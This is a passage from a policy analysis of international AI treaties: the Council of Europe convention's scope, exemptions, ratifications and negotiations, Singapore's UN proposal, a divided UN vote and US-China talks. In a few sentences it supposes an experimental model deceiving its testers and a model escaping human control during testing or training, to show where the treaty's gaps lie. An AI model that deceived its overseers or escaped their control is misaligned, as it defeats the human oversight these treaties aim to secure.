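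The complaints clause is useful mainly for ordinary decisions. If a welfare office used an AI system to refuse someone a disability payment, that person would normally have a right to learn enough to challenge the refusal. If a private insurer used the same system to reject a claim, whether the customer had that right would depend on what the country had promised to do about companies.

### Companies, armies and laboratories

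The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations directly to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

Three of these declarations appear in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The European Union will do the same through its AI Act, which already regulates companies that sell or use AI in Europe. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but didn't specify any. The insurer's customer could therefore rely on the convention's standards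 in Norway, but Ukraine's declaration doesn't show what protection a customer there would have.

The convention doesn't cover national defence. A party also doesn't have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. Research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

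These exemptions exclude much of what CIGI's Protocol on AI Safety is meant to cover. The convention would never apply to a military project and usually wouldn't apply to a company's unreleased model. A government could argue that testing a system that might escape human control isn't exempt, because the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights. But it would have to win that argument before anything went wrong, and the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations on how to interpret the convention.

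One provision requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have come up in research. If a government learned that a company's experimental model had deceived its testers, this clause would give it a reason to tell other parties, though "as appropriate" leaves it a lot of room to keep quiet. CIGI's outline has nothing equivalent in the parent convention.

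### Does it provide for protocols?

The preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and adds that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues. An early draft reproduced by Digital Policy Alert referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" for particular sectors. The negotiators dropped those words, but the change probably makes little difference, since "instruments" covers both kinds.

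The parties must also consult periodically about possible additions and amendments. Neither this clause nor the preamble names a subject for a protocol or sets a date for negotiating one, so the convention gives even less direction than CIGI's list of nine topics.

That needn't prevent protocols. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime gave its parties a similar task in similar words, and they have since agreed on two. The first, on racist material online, opened for signature in 2003, and the second, on electronic evidence, followed in 2022. But the cybercrime convention was already a detailed treaty, and much of its value never depended on the protocols. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the AI convention, whose parties would still have to report to each other and give their citizens a way to complain even if they never adopted another text.

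### One ratification in two years

The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch register still listed only the EU's ratification.

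The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member of the Council of Europe. It signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them has signed separately. The three members will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen that have, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The convention could not have entered into force by December, even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

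States adopted the AI convention in May 2024, and two and a half years later it had one ratification. That is slow for a treaty that needs so few to enter into force. The climate convention needed fifty and was in force less than two years after its adoption. Some governments may be preparing the necessary laws, so the delay doesn't prove that they have lost interest. But it is a reason to doubt CIGI's assumption that states can bring a general treaty into force quickly because it requires little of them.

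### What the negotiators gave up

The best account of the negotiations is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. It draws on documents and seven interviews, including some with people who represented governments, business and civil society in the talks.

The Council of Europe began preparing for a treaty in 2019 and in June 2022 assigned a committee to negotiate it. Serious bargaining started only in spring 2023, partly because the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, slowed the talks until it had a mandate. After more than three years of studies and consultations, governments wrote the framework convention in about a year and had the text ready by March 2024.

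The United States was an observer without a vote, but it and the Commission dominated the talks. They argued mainly over private companies, which the EU wanted the convention to cover by default, with states free to opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had not passed a general AI law and the president had limited power to regulate companies without one. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the Americans. Covering companies by default would have been stricter, but it might have kept all four countries out.

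The final text mostly follows the American position on private companies. Hoxtell describes the result as an opt-in system that leaves companies out unless a state chooses to include them. That is slightly too harsh, because the text obliges every party to address the risks from private companies and to declare how it will do so. A state that did nothing would be in breach, but it would be hard to show that a state had done too little, because "appropriate measures" could mean anything from a licensing law to an information leaflet.

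The sides were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because countries that abuse human rights would then find it hard to join, and partly because they thought a global standard shouldn't let governments use security as an excuse. EU member states control their own security policy and had just removed the subject from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it, and the United States gave way. Each side got the exemption it most needed, which left the convention weaker on both companies and intelligence agencies than either side had originally wanted.

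There was less disagreement about research. Civil society groups asked for clear obligations from the earliest stages of development, since a harmful system could otherwise be developed without anyone examining it. Governments feared that this would hold back innovation and argued that the risks to human rights arise when someone uses a system. They were probably right about biased decisions on welfare payments, but a model that escaped during training could cause harm before anyone had officially used it.

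The talks also became less open. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the drafting group and classified its documents. Officials said this made the talks faster and more candid. Civil society still influenced the text, most notably by securing the requirement to assess AI's risks and impacts. Companies said relatively little because they realised early that the convention was unlikely to create new duties for them. Their attendance dropped considerably after the committee released a working draft in July 2023.

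European governments accepted a less demanding treaty to attract countries outside Europe, above all the United States. The United States signed on the opening day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but none of the three has ratified. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The only party so far is the EU, which can meet its obligations largely by following its own AI Act.

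Hoxtell concludes that even mostly like-minded states found it difficult to agree on binding rules, and that UN talks among a wider range of governments are unlikely to produce meaningful regulation soon. China, India and Russia did not take part in the Council of Europe's negotiations. A global convention would need at least some of them to join, and they would demand their own exemptions.

Still, the experience is a little encouraging for those who want a fuller first treaty than CIGI's. These governments put reporting, complaints and national oversight into the parent convention despite disagreeing about companies. They found this easier because most already had human rights duties they could apply to AI. Hoxtell notes that the convention creates no new rights. Governments have no comparable duties on uncontrollable AI, so negotiators of a safety treaty would start with much less.

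### Singapore's suggestion at the United Nations

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to a count by the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closest to CIGI's idea when he urged states on 26 September to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) quotes this careful wording under the stronger headline *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, and CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) does much the same. Urging states to explore an idea falls well short of proposing a treaty, which would normally involve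 a draft text or at least a request for the Assembly to start negotiations.

The speech gave some idea of what such a convention might cover. Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people seeking biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political, social and economic disruption. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also said all states should have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

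Balakrishnan also thought that states might need a new international institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. The first mainly coordinates standards and radio frequencies, while the second also inspects nuclear facilities. Singapore would have to choose between these models before anyone could judge how much states would have to do under the new institution.

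A halt to AI development was not among the options. Balakrishnan said it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make. His position rules out an agreement like MIRI's draft, but not CIGI's convention or a treaty that requires testing.

The reported speech didn't specify whether any of these measures would go in the convention itself or in later protocols, so it is unclear which duties Singapore's convention would contain from the start. It is also unclear whether Singapore has since put anything in writing.

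### Other calls for international rules

Singapore also joined a declaration that Finland and Norway led during the same week. More than twenty countries and the EU signed it. According to Garekar, it calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI models by governments, in place of self-regulation by companies. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.)

The declaration goes further than Singapore's speech in calling for binding oversight, but the call doesn't bind the governments that made it. They could meet the declaration's aim through a framework convention, a narrow treaty on frontier models or a new agency with its own founding treaty. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the Assembly for a common international legal framework for AI, which could also take any of these forms.

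Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to spend the next year working out a framework for dealing with AI's risks, with all parts of the world included. He warned that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology.

A "framework" may not be a framework convention. A year would be enough for a political declaration, and perhaps for a short treaty if governments were already close to agreement. The committee that wrote the organized crime convention took 23 months, after years of preparation. The Council of Europe's serious bargaining took a year, but it also followed long preparation and involved fewer countries. Governments, not Guterres, decide whether to open treaty negotiations. He leaves office at the end of December 2026,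 so his successor would have to press them to meet the deadline.

### A divided vote

Governments split over a much less ambitious text that same month. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, dates the vote to 25 November. But Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the approval shortly before midnight on the 24th, New York time, so the vote probably took place on the 24th.

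Russia introduced the draft, which would confirm the UN's role in hosting talks on civilian AI and development. It also covered support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The draft did not propose a treaty and would not be binding.

Many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain cited the lack of consensus.

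Some countries that didn't oppose the draft also had concerns. Mexico voted for it but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue. CIGI's convention would face the same complaint if it promised inclusive decisions without paying for delegates to attend.

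The draft was approved by 79 votes to 57, but the vote doesn't measure support for a global AI treaty. Norway voted against the draft two months after leading the call for binding oversight, and the EU, which had signed that declaration, also objected. Russia wrote the draft, which probably added to the opposition. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the committee had approved the text despite Western opposition.

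The committee took recorded votes on twelve of the thirteen texts it dealt with, including one on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3. It was therefore not unusual for the AI draft to need a vote, but its 57 opponents were a large group.

A treaty conference would by default require a two-thirds majority, normally not counting abstentions. Of the 136 countries that voted for or against the Russian draft, 58 percent supported it. That was enough in the committee, but a treaty with the same support would have fallen twelve votes short. A better text, or one from a less divisive sponsor, might attract more support. But a treaty would also impose duties on governments, which the Russian draft did not.

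### The United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China, the other leading AI power, and a channel between the two countries for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026),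 no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

These positions overlap only at a very general level. Almost any government could promise to keep AI under human control. The promise would start to be meaningful if the two countries agreed on which systems it covered and how each could check what the other was building.

Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). That position seems hard to reconcile with CIGI's safety protocol, under which an international council could forbid American companies to build a system. Trump might accept CIGI's parent convention, because it would regulate so little.

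None of these statements commits either country to a framework convention. Talks between the two governments could still help bring one about, for example if the incident channel produced definitions that a treaty could later use. But the talks could also take the place of a convention. If the United States and China reached an agreement that suited them both, they would have less reason to join a convention in which other countries could ask for more, and a treaty without them would not cover the most advanced developers.

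### Have the institutes' drafts influenced governments?

The 2026 statements closely resemble the institutes' proposals. Balakrishnan's first two dangers are the two that Cass-Beggs and colleagues concentrate on, and he also suggests a framework convention. But this isn't good evidence that Singapore took the idea from CIGI, because the climate convention is a famous model and researchers and AI companies have been warning about these dangers for years. A diplomat could easily combine the two without having read a think tank's paper.

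Balakrishnan named two international organisations as examples in the reported speech, but no institute's draft. News reports of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, Guterres's call and the committee vote don't mention one either. Governments may still have used these drafts, since ministers seldom name their sources in speeches and officials often use papers they never cite in public. It is unclear whether any government has formally cited an institute's draft convention.

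Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted CIGI's 2025 workshop on AI and national security, so some Canadian officials have discussed these risks with Cass-Beggs at length. But that doesn't make CIGI's draft treaty Canadian policy.

The Council of Europe's convention did not draw on CIGI's draft, because its negotiators had settled the main elements years earlier. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, did have a documented influence on it. In June 2021 the institute published a primer on the main ideas in the Council of Europe's feasibility study. Hoxtell records that the preparatory committee built on both the primer and the study when it set out the possible elements of a treaty that December. The institute later helped the Council of Europe develop a voluntary method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which officials from member and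 observer states have tried out.

The Turing Institute had a large advantage over CIGI because the Council of Europe had already decided to look into a treaty and wanted help. The UN has no committee looking into one. If the General Assembly created such a committee, its members would need definitions, options and draft articles within months, and a think tank with a finished text would be much more likely to help than one with an outline.
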